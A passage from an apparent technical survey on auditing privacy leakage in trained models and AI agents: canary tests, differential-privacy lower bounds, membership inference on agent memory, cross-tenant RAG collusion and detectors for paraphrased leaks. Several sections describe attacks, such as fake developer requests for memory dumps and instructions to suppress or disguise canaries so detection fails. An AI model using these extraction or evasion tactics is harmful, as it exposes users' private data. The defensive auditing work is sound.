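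Haghifam and colleagues consider a program that takes n records, each a long list of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and publishes their average with some error ρ. The attacker sees the average and one record, and must decide whether that record was among the n. Earlier work had shown the conditions under which an attacker who knows the population perfectly can succeed. Haghifam and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, an attacker who has to learn about the population from examples may need on the order of n + n²ρ² of them. With 10,000 records and an error of 0.1, that is roughly a million examples, or 100 times the size of the dataset.

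The attacks that auditors use in practice work with about as many examples as the training set contains, and use them only to decide how high a score must be to count as "present". More examples wouldn't help, because the score doesn't account for how the population's features vary together. In the same setting, an attacker who already knows how those features vary together needs at most about 100 examples. Haghifam and colleagues conclude that current audits may underestimate the risk from a well-informed attacker. Their proof covers only averages of bell-shaped data, so how much real audits of language models underestimate this risk is an open question.

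An auditor who plants a canary knows how it was made, but still has to separate its trace from the traces of everyone else's data. Aketi and colleagues, for example, had to estimate ordinary users' votes from a separate sample before they could score their canary users.

### Using the whole score

Labeling each canary "included" or "excluded" based on its score discards information, because a score far above the threshold counts the same as one just above it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full scores.

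At every training step of DP-SGD, their auditor measures how far the noisy update moves in the direction that a given canary would push it. The sum of these measurements over 2,500 steps is the canary's score. A sum of many small random contributions tends towards a bell curve, so the scores of the excluded canaries form one bell curve and those of the included canaries form another, shifted upwards. The auditor estimates the centre and width of each curve, computes a 95% confidence region for these four numbers, and reports the smallest ε implied by any pair of curves in the region.

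The gain is large because the revealing outputs are rare. With the training settings that Agrawal and colleagues list, including a canary shifts its score by about 1.6 standard deviations, so an auditor who guessed on every canary would be right about 78% of the time. The high ε comes from extreme scores in the tails of the curves, which an auditor who counts correct guesses rarely sees. The new method estimates the tails from the middle of the curves, where there is plenty of data.

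The researchers compared it with Steinke and colleagues' method and one that Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues published in 2025. They trained an image classifier with a claimed ε of 8, first correctly and then with three deliberate mistakes of a kind programmers have made in practice.

| Training run | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Gaussian method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
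| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the actual limit on each example | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Examples sampled twice as often as claimed | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

An audit exposes a mistake if its lower bound is above 8. The Gaussian method exposed all three mistakes, the 2025 method exposed two, and the original method exposed none. The original method could not have exposed any, because with 5,000 canaries even perfect guesses certify a lower bound of only 7.42. The Gaussian method can exceed that ceiling because it assumes a shape for the distribution of scores instead of counting wrong guesses. It also gave tighter bounds with 100 canaries than the other two did with nearly 2,500.

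The bound is valid only if the Gaussian assumption holds. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that for their settings the true curve departs from a Gaussian one by about 2 × 10^-8, far less than their δ of 10^-5. They also found that real scores matched simulated ones except in the extreme tails, where there were few scores to compare. Modi and colleagues are more cautious about Gaussian shortcuts. They show that the exact shape is not Gaussian if training uses a random subset of the data or if the auditor sees only the final model, and they recommend treating such results as heuristic unless the auditor can justify the assumed shape. The method also requires access to the internals of training, so someone who can only chat with an agent cannot use it.

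### Bounds that are too high

A lower bound is only valid if the auditor chose the test before looking at the results. Many auditors instead try a range of thresholds on one set of trained models and report the highest ε. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of overstating ε, the chance that at least one overstates it could be as high as 64%. Tests at different thresholds on the same models aren't independent, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

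The auditor can fix this problem by dividing the permitted error among all the tests, or by choosing the threshold on some models and measuring the rates on others. Modi and colleagues tried both on models trained with DP-SGD. Dividing the error often left almost no bound. Using separate models gave a bound above zero, but it was often three to ten times looser than the shortcut's. They point out that several well-known audits with nearly tight results relied on this shortcut, on Gaussian extrapolation, or on both. Their own main results also use both, to make their proposed defence look as bad as possible, and they report the stricter figures in an appendix.

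### What a high or a low bound proves

If the auditor follows the rules, a high lower bound is strong evidence of privacy loss even when the attack is clumsy, because a clumsy attack that succeeds still shows that information leaked. Audits are therefore good at refuting privacy claims. *Debugging Differential Privacy*, for example, uses one to show that a supposedly private training algorithm was flawed.

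A low bound does not show that privacy loss is small. *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?* (2021) warns that "this method can only prove that a model is not private". The bound may be low because the auditor chose a canary that the system ignores, looked in the wrong channel, or ran too few trials. The clean runs in the previous section give an upper bound on the leak rate for probes like those the auditor sent, but no number of clean runs gives an upper bound on ε, which depends on the worst record and the most revealing output. Keinan and colleagues worry that one-run audits could become a "fig leaf" for algorithms with poor privacy.

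Auditors reasonably answer that the proven upper bounds are often not much use either. Modi and colleagues note that image classifiers trained privately to more than 80% accuracy on a standard test needed a proven ε of about 8. An ε of 8 rules out very little, because it allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 3,000. The guarantee also assumes an attacker with more access than most real ones have. An audit measures how well the best known attacks work under realistic conditions, and the lower bound it gives can only rise as people invent better attacks. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* adds that an audit can find bugs and wrong settings that a proof doesn't cover, and can assess models that have no formal guarantee.

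Modi and colleagues propose that designers use the audited bound as a target. Their method removes the most unusual examples during training. It has the same proven ε as ordinary DP-SGD, but its audited bound is close to zero. They concede that this could mean either that the method is more private or that existing audits miss the remaining leakage.

There is some reason to suspect the second explanation, because canaries are unusual by design and a filter for unusual examples will tend to remove them. The filter also removes data from unusual people. In a test with coloured digits, when a minority group made up 0.5% of its class, the filter discarded all of the minority's examples and about 1% of the majority's. The discarded data is safer because the model hardly learned from it, but the low score is weak evidence about the privacy of the examples that stayed in.

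A positive control can make a low bound more informative. Suppose an auditor runs 100 trials of each kind on a copy of the system with a deliberate leak and gets the maximum bound of 3.28, then runs the same test on the real system and gets a bound of zero. The auditor can then rule out a weak detector or too few trials as the reason the test found no leak of that kind and severity.

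## Do privacy-loss bounds carry over to prompts, retrieval and memory?

The experiment behind these bounds carries over well. An auditor can toss a coin to decide whether to plant a canary in an agent's prompt or memory, just as with training data, and then guess from the outputs whether it was planted. But the resulting privacy loss ε is often less useful. Designers of private training add noise and claim an ε that an audit can check. Most agents store and retrieve notes without noise, so there is no claimed ε to test.

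### Zero dependence as the standard

If user A saves a random string, A's agent should be able to repeat it. The agent could hardly do so if A had never saved the string, so the privacy loss measured from A's own account is practically unlimited, which shows only that the memory works.

Across a forbidden boundary, nothing that user B sees should depend on A's private data. For every set S of possible outputs in B's context,

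P[output in S | canary in A] = P[output in S | other text in A]

This is differential privacy with ε and δ both zero. In an audit, it is the null hypothesis, which the auditor tries to refute. An ε of 1 would count as strong protection in private training, but it could let someone at company B guess with 73% accuracy whether company A's files contain a particular record. Few customers would accept that from a vendor that promised to keep their data separate.

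Ordinary access control should also deliver zero leakage. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) analyses a model of a shared search service in which the software compares each query only with the documents of the user's own tenant. Accounts at other tenants therefore learn nothing about those documents unless access control fails. A few features mix users' data by design, such as text suggestions learned from everyone's e-mails, and a small ε may be a sensible target for those.

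### Testing for dependence with a coin

The auditor prepares a canary and a decoy of the same length and format, and tosses a coin to decide which one goes into A's memory. The decoy keeps the number of notes the same, so only the content differs. The auditor then runs a fixed probe from B's account, records every channel, and guesses which text A holds without knowing how the coin fell. Before the next trial, the auditor restores both accounts to their earlier state, because a leftover canary would spoil the comparison.

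If nothing crosses the boundary, each guess has a 50% chance of being right. In 100 trials, the probability of at least 59 correct guesses is then about 4%, and the probability of at least 66 is below 0.1%.

These probabilities hold even if the trials resemble each other. Similar results from probes on the same account weaken a bound on the leak rate, but they cannot cause extra false alarms here, because outputs that don't depend on the coins can't help anyone guess them. Similarity does make a clean result weaker evidence, since a hundred similar trials may all miss the same fault.

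The trials with a decoy also serve as a control group, even for probes that name the canary. If the canary appears in a log only because the probe contained it, it will appear equally often when the decoy is planted.

The experiment can also detect influence that never repeats the canary. In Yang and colleagues' hospital tests, for example, a preference for "nonzero" over exact counts spread between users. Suppose an auditor plants such a preference on heads, and it changes B's answer to "nonzero" 60% of the time. If B otherwise always gets the exact count, an auditor who guesses "planted" for "nonzero" and "not planted" for an exact count will be right in 80% of trials.

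### What *ContextLeak* measured

*ContextLeak* applies the coin-flip design to in-context learning, in which a developer puts worked examples in the prompt to show the model what to do. The private data is in the prompt, as it is when an agent retrieves a note. If the coin lands heads, the auditor replaces one example with a canary. The canaries were random hexadecimal strings, false facts, and strings of 16 rare words and word fragments.

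Besides asking directly whether the canary is in the prompt, the researchers tried two other kinds of query. One presents the canary as if it were a new example and asks for its label. The other asks only about text that looks out of place, without naming the canary. The researchers also used a program to reword the best query, which improved the results only slightly.

The first three defences tested add no noise. Two were instructions not to reveal the examples, and the third had GPT-5 compare each output with the prompt and block anything private. GPT-5 stopped an ordinary attack that asked for all the examples. But on every large model tested, the canary queries still revealed whether the canary was in the prompt, because the answer was only a 1 or a 0 and contained no private text to block.

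The other defences have a claimed ε. They split the examples into groups, run the model on each group, and add random noise as they combine the answers. For classification, they count each group's answer as a vote and add noise to the counts before choosing the winner. For longer texts, they average the embeddings of the answers, add noise to the average, and return whichever of several answers written without the private examples is closest to the result.

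*SnapAudit* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2025) audited the same voting method with many more trials and a different calculation. The table compares its results on news articles with the range that *ContextLeak* found across four datasets and three models.

| Claimed ε | *ContextLeak*, all tests | Xia and colleagues, voting method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54–0.87 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.91–1.23 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 1.41–1.72 | 3.93 |
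| 8 | 1.95–2.16 | 7.88 |
| No noise | 2.18–2.81 | not tested |

Measured leakage rose with the claimed ε in all 12 of *ContextLeak*'s combinations of dataset and model, so the audit does respond to weaker protection. But the measured values level off at around 2, and much of that plateau comes from how they are calculated. *ContextLeak* fixed the false-positive rate (FPR) at 10%, which caps its main lower bound, ln(TPR/FPR), at ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. Higher values have to come from the mirror-image formula, ln((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)), which exceeds 2.30 only when the true-positive rate (TPR) passes 91%.

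With Gaussian noise set for an ε of 8 and a δ of 10^-5, even the best possible attack detects only about 65% of canaries at a false-positive rate of 10%, which gives an estimated ε of 1.9 under this rule. *ContextLeak* suggests that splitting the examples into groups protects them even without noise, and that the theory may be loose. The fixed false-positive rate is a simpler explanation for much of the gap between the theoretical and measured ε when the theoretical ε is high.

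*ContextLeak* calls its figures lower bounds but reports no confidence intervals for them, and puts the measured rates straight into the formula. Ignoring sampling error can make a large difference with 100 runs, the study's default. If the auditor detects 47 of 50 canaries and raises 5 false alarms in 50 runs without a canary, the raw formula gives 2.7. The Clopper–Pearson correction reduces this to about 1.6.

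The accuracy figures are probably also a little high. In most of the plots, accuracy is above 50% even at a claimed ε of zero, where the model never sees the examples. The researchers attribute this to chance variation in the guesses. But they also chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy at each ε, and doing that on the same runs would raise the figures.

In other respects the study is designed to test the worst case. The auditor knows the canary, asks about it directly, and sees the noisy vote counts or embedding instead of the final answer a user would get. The results therefore don't show how often ordinary questions would reveal an example, and they cover only single questions, not conversations in which an attacker builds on earlier answers.

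A model that fails to follow the query can appear private. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, *ContextLeak*'s accuracy stayed between 50% and 53%, even with no noise. Xia and colleagues measured nearly all of the claimed privacy loss on the same model in their main experiments, using other datasets and their own wording.

### Checking a claimed ε

Xia and colleagues could get close to the claimed values because they controlled the whole system and could separate the model from the noise. At the most predictable setting, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so they collected 10,000 answers without noise and simulated the noise 400,000 times, which takes little compute. Their figures are lower bounds at 95% confidence.

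The audit of the voting method also used the known Gaussian shape of the noise, which allows a higher bound than counting mistakes does. For two other methods, which don't use Gaussian noise, the bounds stopped at about 8 even when the claimed ε was 16, because 50,000 trials were too few to certify a higher value.

The audits found mistakes that made the privacy loss higher than claimed. A standard formula for the amount of noise fails at high ε, so a system that claimed 16 had a privacy loss of at least 17.3. The designers of the embedding method had underestimated how much one example can move the average when there is only one group, and the measured bound was about 13 against a claimed ε of 8. The researchers also planted a common programming error, passing the variance to a function that takes the standard deviation, and measured 9.6 against a claimed 8.

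In each of these cases, ε is informative because someone had promised a particular value. Most agent memories have no promised ε and no separate noise step to simulate. The model's own randomness does weaken the evidence of leakage. When Xia and colleagues made the model's word choices very random, the bound for a claimed ε of 4 fell from 3.9 to 2.6. But nobody designed that randomness to protect anything, and a developer may change the setting at any time.

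### Many accounts, one index

Even a correct guarantee for each account can understate how much information leaks to several accounts together. Burnat studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a service searches a company's documents and gives the best matches to a language model. To protect the documents, the service adds enough Gaussian noise to each document's match score, before choosing the top few, to guarantee a certain ε per account.

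Several employees, or one person with several accounts, can send the same query and pool the results. Averaging cancels out much of the noise. With k accounts, the noise in the average is √k times smaller, and so

joint ε ≈ √k × ε per account

If each account has the advertised ε of 1, the joint ε is 3.16 for ten accounts and 7.07 for fifty, where simple addition would give 50 for the latter. The square-root rule is only approximate once the joint ε exceeds about 1. A sharper formula in the same paper adds a small term, raising these figures to about 3.3 and 8.0. To keep the joint ε of fifty accounts near 1, the service would have to limit each account to an ε of about 0.14.

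The result assumes that the service draws fresh noise for every query, adds it before choosing the documents, and keeps the same embedding model throughout the audit period. It also assumes that all the accounts can search the same index. The result covers only which documents the service retrieves, not what the language model writes about them.

Burnat tested the rule by simulating the noisy scores for a single document, with 10,000 queries per account and an ε of 4 each. Burnat measured the attack's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a run with the document than to a run without it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC rose from 0.531 for one account to 0.638 for twenty, as the square-root rule predicts. An auditor who tested only one account would have reported a result barely better than chance.

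Leakage was much smaller in a realistic search. With a million passages and a very weak guarantee (an ε of 16), attackers who saw only the retrieved documents had an AUC of 0.500 (chance) with one account and 0.539 with twenty. Using the scores hidden from users gave an AUC of 0.582. The square root therefore describes how fast worst-case leakage can grow, and the actual leakage may be slight.

Collusion across tenants matters only if access control fails. When Burnat assumed a fault that let outsiders search the victim's index, the outsiders did as well as insiders. Without such a fault, each account's leakage is zero, and pooling any number of accounts still gives zero. The strict standard therefore has a practical advantage, because the operator of a service with a positive ε has to guess how many accounts might cooperate. An auditor can simulate collusion by running probes from several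 accounts and pooling the outputs before guessing.

### Asking an agent what it remembers

An attacker who suspects a fact may only want to know whether an agent has stored it. *MRMMIA* (Chen, Pang and Wang, 2026) tests this kind of membership inference on chat memory. Given a candidate statement, another language model writes five questions about its details, such as the date of a purchase or the name of the shop. Each question also asks how the agent knows. A model then scores how well the answers match the statement.

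The researchers tested this attack on two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, with conversations from three datasets and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Using only the answers, the attack achieved an AUC between 0.97 and 1.00 and identified 45% to 91% of the stored statements at a false-positive rate of 1%. When it also had access to the retrieved notes, it identified 86% to 99%.

When the question did not ask the agent for its source, the share of stored statements identified at the 1% false-positive rate fell to zero. An agent may infer that the user reads special offers in a shopping app because the app sends them out, although no note contains this. When asked for its source, it tends to explain the inference. An instruction to keep memories private hardly helped. On one dataset, it lowered the share identified in Mem0 only from 72% to 69%.

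These numbers don't measure leakage between users. The attacker talks to the agent that holds the memory and is assumed to have no access to other users' memories. A detection rate of 72% at a false-positive rate of 1% corresponds to a raw ε of 4.3, but the agent is supposed to use these facts to answer its own user.

The questions could still be useful in an audit across a boundary. An auditor could decide by coin flip whether to plant a statement in A's memory, then ask the five questions from B. The AUC from B should be 0.5 if nothing leaks. Asking them from A as well would give a positive control.

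### Did private text end up in training?

Private text can also cross a boundary if a provider uses it to train the next model after promising not to. Planted strings are a poor test for this when the provider trains with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of teaching the model to reproduce text. In an experiment in *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026), random strings gave an AUC of 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

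Their alternative is to train a detectable habit into the model. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and asks for answers in a distinctive style, such as with a certain row of emojis. The auditor then rates answers highly if they follow the style when the marker is present. If the provider trains on the documents and the ratings, the new model should become slightly more likely to use the style whenever it sees the marker.

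The researchers trained 100 small models on each of two datasets, half with the documents and half without. Canaries made up 1% of the training examples. On the first dataset, the test detected 67% of the models trained on the documents (90% interval 33% to 77%) at a false-positive rate of 10%, and the AUC was 0.756. On the second, it detected 60%. The effect disappeared when canaries made up less than 0.1% of the examples.

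An alarm from this test is a reason to investigate, but not proof. The researchers calculate that 87% of alarms would be correct if half of all providers broke their promise. If only one in twenty did, about 26% would be correct. The 1% share is demanding because it means about 310 examples in a training set of 31,000, all of which must survive the provider's filtering. The test also needs token probabilities, which some services hide.

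An outside auditor can't randomize whether a provider trains on private documents, and has no comparison copy of the model known not to have been trained on them. The auditor could instead invent many markers, plant a random half of them, and check whether the model responds more strongly to the planted half. This would make the test more like the one-run audits of training by Steinke and colleagues.

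### When to report ε and when to report a leak rate

A lower bound on ε is worth reporting when a designer has claimed a value for ε, as in the systems that Xia and colleagues audited. It can also be used to predict the effects of combined access, such as pooling accounts. The bound can be misleading for an ordinary agent whose boundary should let nothing through.

Suppose an auditor plants a 64-digit random string in 300 trials and a decoy in another 300, and finds the string in B's output three times, all in trials where it was planted. The string almost certainly leaked, but the Clopper–Pearson intervals include a true-positive rate as low as 0.2% and a false-positive rate as high as 1.2%, so the lower bound on ε is zero. The leak rate, estimated at 1% with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2.9%, is much more informative.

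The problem is that the calculation estimates the false-positive rate by counting, although the length of the string already shows that a chance match is practically impossible. Differential privacy can still describe this leak, through δ. With ε set to zero, the definition becomes

δ ≥ TPR − FPR

For a long random string the false-positive rate is practically zero, so δ must be at least as large as the leak rate.

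When A's data changes B's answers without appearing in them, the same difference is the natural figure to report. An auditor can state, for example, that planting a note in A's memory raised B's rate of wrong answers by 12 percentage points. Estimating this takes more trials than searching for a string, because B's answers vary even without the note. If B answers wrongly in 10% of 300 trials with the note and 10% of 300 trials without it, the note could still be raising the rate by up to about 4 percentage points. Finding no copy of a planted string in 300 independent trials would give an upper bound of 1%, but only for leaks that repeat the string.

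## How often do canaries miss leaks that are paraphrased or summarised?

Nobody has measured this rate for agents in general, and the best evidence comes from two different experiments. In a hand-labelled sample of outputs, a search for exact matches missed 12% of the leaks. In a test of agent memory, summarising the conversations cut the number of canaries an attacker could extract by about 60%, while the agent recalled ordinary facts almost as well as before. Most of the strings that a canary audit of that agent searched for would no longer exist.

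A canary can miss a leak in two ways. Suppose user A tells an agent, "My locker code is 4417-QX, and I start chemotherapy on Monday", and the locker code is the canary. If user B's agent later mentions "a code beginning with 4417", an exact search misses the leak, though a better detector would catch it. But the agent may have saved only "starts chemotherapy Monday", in which case B can learn about the chemotherapy and no search for the code will detect the leak.

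### What summarising does to canaries and to facts

Chen and colleagues studied deployment-time memorisation, their term for user information that someone can recover from an agent's saved memory instead of the model's parameters. (They also call the study *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents*.) They took 500 test cases from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. They put three canaries into each history, in sentences such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829", at random places that the benchmark's question did not depend on.

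The agent stored each history in the user's own words, as key personal facts, or as one sentence per session. It retrieved one, three or six of the stored pieces for each request. Some probes were direct requests for the token, some were questions about what the agent remembered about the user, and some were demands for a memory dump, written as if from a developer. Only a verbatim copy of the canary counted as extraction.

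The researchers also had the agent answer the benchmark's questions to see whether its memory was still useful. A language model split each expected answer into two or three facts, marked whether each could be reworded or had to appear word for word, and checked how many the agent got right. The table shows averages over the three retrieval settings.

| What the agent stored | Canaries extracted, Gemma 3 12B | Canaries extracted, GPT-4o-mini | Word-for-word facts recalled, Gemma 3 12B | Word-for-word facts recalled, GPT-4o-mini |
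|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own words | 73% | 70% | 40% | 37% |
| Key facts | 29% | 28% | 37% | 34% |
| One sentence per session | 27% | 2% | 32% | 32% |

Recall of facts that could be reworded barely changed on Gemma, from about 44% to 43%. Canary extraction fell similarly with a third model, Llama 3.1 8B (68% to 24% with key facts, on 100 cases), and on a second set of conversations (82% to 30%, on 50 cases).

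Chen and colleagues conclude that summaries drop random strings and keep facts that can be reworded. That is probably only part of the explanation, because ordinary facts that needed exact wording also survived fairly well. There is little reason to keep a meaningless session token in a summary, whereas the benchmark tests facts a user might want an agent to remember, so the canaries may have disappeared mainly because they were unimportant. If so, a canary that looks worth remembering would give a fairer test.

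The loss seems to happen when the agent writes its notes. When Gemma's memory held the user's own words, retrieving six pieces instead of one raised extraction from 47% to 90%. When it held summaries of the same histories, retrieving more made almost no difference, and direct and indirect questions succeeded equally often, as one would expect if a summary either contains the canary or doesn't. In the second set of conversations, which had many more sessions, retrieving more of the key-fact notes did raise extraction, from 20% to 34%. GPT-4o-mini refused the fake developer's request every time, even when its memory contained the full canary, so a zero from that probe doesn't show what the agent has stored.

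Suppose an operator switches from storing full transcripts to storing key facts, and runs the same canary audit before and after. Measured leakage will fall by more than half, even though the ordinary facts are still in memory and a plain question still retrieves them. If the permission filter between A and B failed, B could probably get A's facts about as easily as before.

That last step is an inference, because the study measured whether an agent could answer its own user's questions, not whether an attacker could extract the same facts. An agent might discuss an illness with the patient but refuse to tell a stranger about it. Still, the privacy gain in the study applies only to canaries, and nothing in the results suggests that it extends to real facts.

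Auditors usually check that A can still retrieve the canary. This check partly corrects for canaries lost in summarisation if the auditor runs it after the agent has written its summaries and counts only the probes for canaries that pass. If 300 probes each look for a different canary and 29% of the canaries survive, 87 probes count. If none of those probes finds a leak, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate is about 3.4%, compared with 1% if all 300 counted.

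### What remains after deletion

In a smaller run with 50 histories, Chen and colleagues asked the system to forget the canaries, then repeated the probes. They compared five ways of handling the request. The percentages are the share of canaries the probes could still recover on Gemma.

| What the system did | User's own words | Key facts | One sentence per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 79% | 21% | 19% |
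| Removed the canary from the original text only | 0% | 21% | 19% |
| Removed it from the original text and wrote new summaries | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Removed it from every copy and dropped empty notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replaced it with "[REDACTED]" in every copy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same result with key facts, 20% in the control and 22% after deletion from the original text only.

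Compared with the control, deleting the original text removed no canaries from the summaries. The residue was only about 20% because most canaries had never got into the summaries. A diagnosis or a home address is more likely to survive summarising than a session token, so the share of real facts left behind by the same deletion could be much higher.

The zeros in the last three rows may also be too encouraging. The deletion procedure was given the exact string to remove, and the detector looked for that same string. A user who asks an agent to forget an illness supplies no such string, and a summary might mention only regular appointments with a gastroenterologist. Replacing text in every copy works only if the software recognises every copy. Writing new summaries should be more reliable, provided someone has properly cleaned the original. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching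 can't detect facts that can be paraphrased, and they leave the study of traces in embeddings and caches to later work.

### Exact matches and leaked meaning

In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) study the other failure, where the information leaks in altered form. They attacked four test systems with five models. Two systems had a memory, one searched documents and one used a tool. They then sampled 200 outputs and judged by hand whether each revealed none, part or all of the sensitive content, whatever the wording. They compared these labels with the automatic search for exact matches.

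| Hand label | Exact match found | No exact match |
|---|---|---|
| All of the content leaked | 88 | 0 |
| Part of the content leaked | 0 | 12 |
| Nothing leaked | 0 | 100 |

The exact search missed 12 of 100 leaks (95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the miss rate: 6.4% to 20.0%). All 12 were partial leaks. The search found all 88 complete leaks, so if the sample is representative, the miss rate for complete leaks is below about 3.3% with 95% confidence.

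An exact search would probably miss more than 12% of the leaks in everyday use. Many of the attack prompts asked for "exact" or "verbatim" text, which makes the model more likely to copy, whereas people asking ordinary questions get reworded answers far more often.

The sample also differs from the main experiments. It contains no output with an exact match that revealed only part of the content, although such outputs were common on the document-search system. With three of the five models on that system, 80% of attacks recovered at least one of the two retrieved documents and none recovered both. Either the sample doesn't reflect the experiments well or the labellers used a narrower definition of "exact match" than the published one. Outputs from the same prompts also tend to be similar, which makes the interval too narrow.

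The same caution applies to the study's control prompts, which left out the instructions to reveal data. With these prompts, the share of GPT-4o's tool calls that leaked fell from 99% to zero. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the attacks caused the leaks, which is probably mostly right. But both figures depend on exact extraction, which would miss any leaks that had only changed form.

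A canary can also miss a leak that involves no rewording, if it was planted in a document that doesn't leak. The document-search system held five documents, and one of those documents never leaked with any of the same three models. An auditor whose only canary was in that document would have found no leak, even though the other four leaked repeatedly.

### Comparing detectors

The simplest improvement on an exact search is to normalise the text first, for example by ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. This catches trivial changes and adds almost no false alarms. The next step is to tolerate a few errors by using edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another.

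*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) uses both steps. The benchmark tests agents for discrimination and includes a canary to reveal whether its private test questions have leaked. The detector slides a window along the text and divides the edit distance by the length of the longer string. It raises a flag when the similarity reaches 0.85, which allows up to four errors in the 28-character canary. It raised no flags on 528 pieces of text known to be clean, and the highest similarity was 0.308. This result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 0.57%, but the real rate is probably far lower because the highest similarity was well below the threshold.

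Tolerating errors is riskier when an auditor plants many similar canaries. The AgentFairBench canary has 22 characters that describe its purpose, followed by six random ones. If every tenant's canary had the same 22-character opening followed by six random hexadecimal digits, about one pair in twenty would differ by four edits or fewer, and the detector could attribute a leak to the wrong tenant. Making the whole string random avoids this.

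Edit distance also fails when the changes are larger. If the agent puts a space after every character, a 28-character window holds only half the canary and few of its characters line up with the original, so the similarity falls far below 0.85. Encoding or translating the text also evades the detector, and Morla and colleagues say that no canary catches paraphrased content.

A detector has to compare meanings to catch paraphrased leaks. It can embed the planted fact and the output, then measure how close the embeddings are. This takes little compute, but it is better at recognising a subject than a detail. The embeddings of "her blood type is AB negative" and "her blood type is O positive" will usually be close together, although only one of these sentences reveals the planted fact. A short fact in a long answer may also barely change the answer's embedding.

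A language model judge can read the details, but it often disagrees with the embedding rule. Chen and colleagues used both to decide whether an agent's answer matched the expected one, which is much the same task as recognising a leaked fact. With key facts in memory and three retrieved pieces, the embedding rule accepted 55% of Gemma's answers and the judge accepted 43%. Over 4,500 answers, their agreement was 0.54 for Gemma and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 19% of cases, the judge accepted the answer as a whole even though it contained less than half of the expected facts.

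False alarms are the main drawback of using a judge. The judge in the benchmark of agent teams missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean passages. At that false-alarm rate, 10,000 clean probes would produce about 480 false flags. If ten more probes leaked, the judge would catch about nine of them, and fewer than 2% of the flags would be genuine. Subtracting the expected false flags wouldn't help, because chance alone can move their number by about 40 in either direction, enough to hide nine real leaks.

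| Detector | What it can find | What it tends to miss | False flags in 10,000 clean outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised exact match | Copies, including changes of case or spacing | Misspelt, encoded or reworded text | Practically none for a long random string |
| Edit distance with a threshold | Copies with a few errors | Encoded or reworded text | None in 528 tests, so at most about 57 |
| Embedding similarity | Reworded passages on the same subject | Changed details, and short facts in long answers | Depends on the threshold |
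| Model judge | Reworded and partial leaks | 7.4% of leaks in one test | 480 in the same test |

Someone has to read the flagged outputs, and at two minutes each, 480 take 16 hours. A coin-flip design with decoys can avoid some of this work, because false flags should be equally common whether or not the auditor planted the fact. But with 10,000 trials of each kind, a difference of less than about 0.6 percentage points would be indistinguishable from chance. Giving the judge a narrower question also helps. In the audit of five commercial assistants, the judge only had to compare each reply with one planted value, and it was right 99% of the time.

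For most audits it makes sense to run the string search on everything and treat each match as a leak. The judge can then examine a smaller set of outputs where a planted fact would be relevant, and people can check what it flags.

### Does paraphrase matter to someone copying a document store?

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, argue that paraphrase is a minor problem in detecting the attack they want to stop, in which someone sends many questions to reconstruct a company's document store. Their system, CanaryRAG, inserts random strings into the retrieved documents and cuts off the answer as soon as one appears.

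An attacker who knows this can tell the model to leave out strange strings, or to encode, translate or paraphrase its answer. CanaryRAG therefore runs each request a second time in parallel, with an added instruction to print the canaries. The second run usually prints them if the request is legitimate. Instructions to hide or disguise text tend to interfere with the second run too, and the system raises an alarm when too few canaries appear.

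| Attack | Detected by searching the answer | Detected with the second run as well |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to evade | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Suppresses the canaries | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Disguises the output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

In the last two attacks, the attacker also put the harmful instruction after a harmless first task. The 23.4% gives an idea of how poorly a plain string search does when an attacker disguises the output. The second run recovers most of the loss because it checks for signs of evasion, which doesn't require recognising the disguised text.

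Xie and colleagues reason that a person copying a document store wants the original wording, order and technical detail, which a paraphrase loses. The copier also can't tell which parts of a paraphrase the model made up. This argument is reasonable for a novel or a technical manual. Their main measure of success relies on the same reasoning, and counts a passage as recovered only if the output shares enough of its word sequence and is close to it in meaning. An accurate summary in different words may therefore not count as recovery.

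The argument doesn't work for personal facts such as a diagnosis, which fits in one sentence and does the same harm in any wording. Doubt about whether the model invented the diagnosis is little protection, because an attacker can ask again or check elsewhere, and an employer might act on a rumour. Xie and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to prevent large-scale copying and do not promise privacy for any individual fact.

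CanaryRAG works only because the model ignores the random strings when it answers ordinary questions. The canaries were in the context every time, but false alarms occurred on only 0.08% to 0.15% of ordinary queries. The same behaviour can hide leaks in audits across a boundary. If a broken filter puts A's documents into B's context and B asks ordinary questions, B's answers could reveal A's facts every time, yet the canary might appear in fewer than two answers in a thousand. An auditor who searched only the answers would miss nearly all of these leaks, while a search of the assembled context would find them.

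As designed, the second run would not raise an alarm here either, because B isn't trying to hide anything. An auditor could adapt it by giving each tenant's documents different strings. If the second run in B's session then printed one of A's strings, that would reveal the leak.

### Leaks that leave no text

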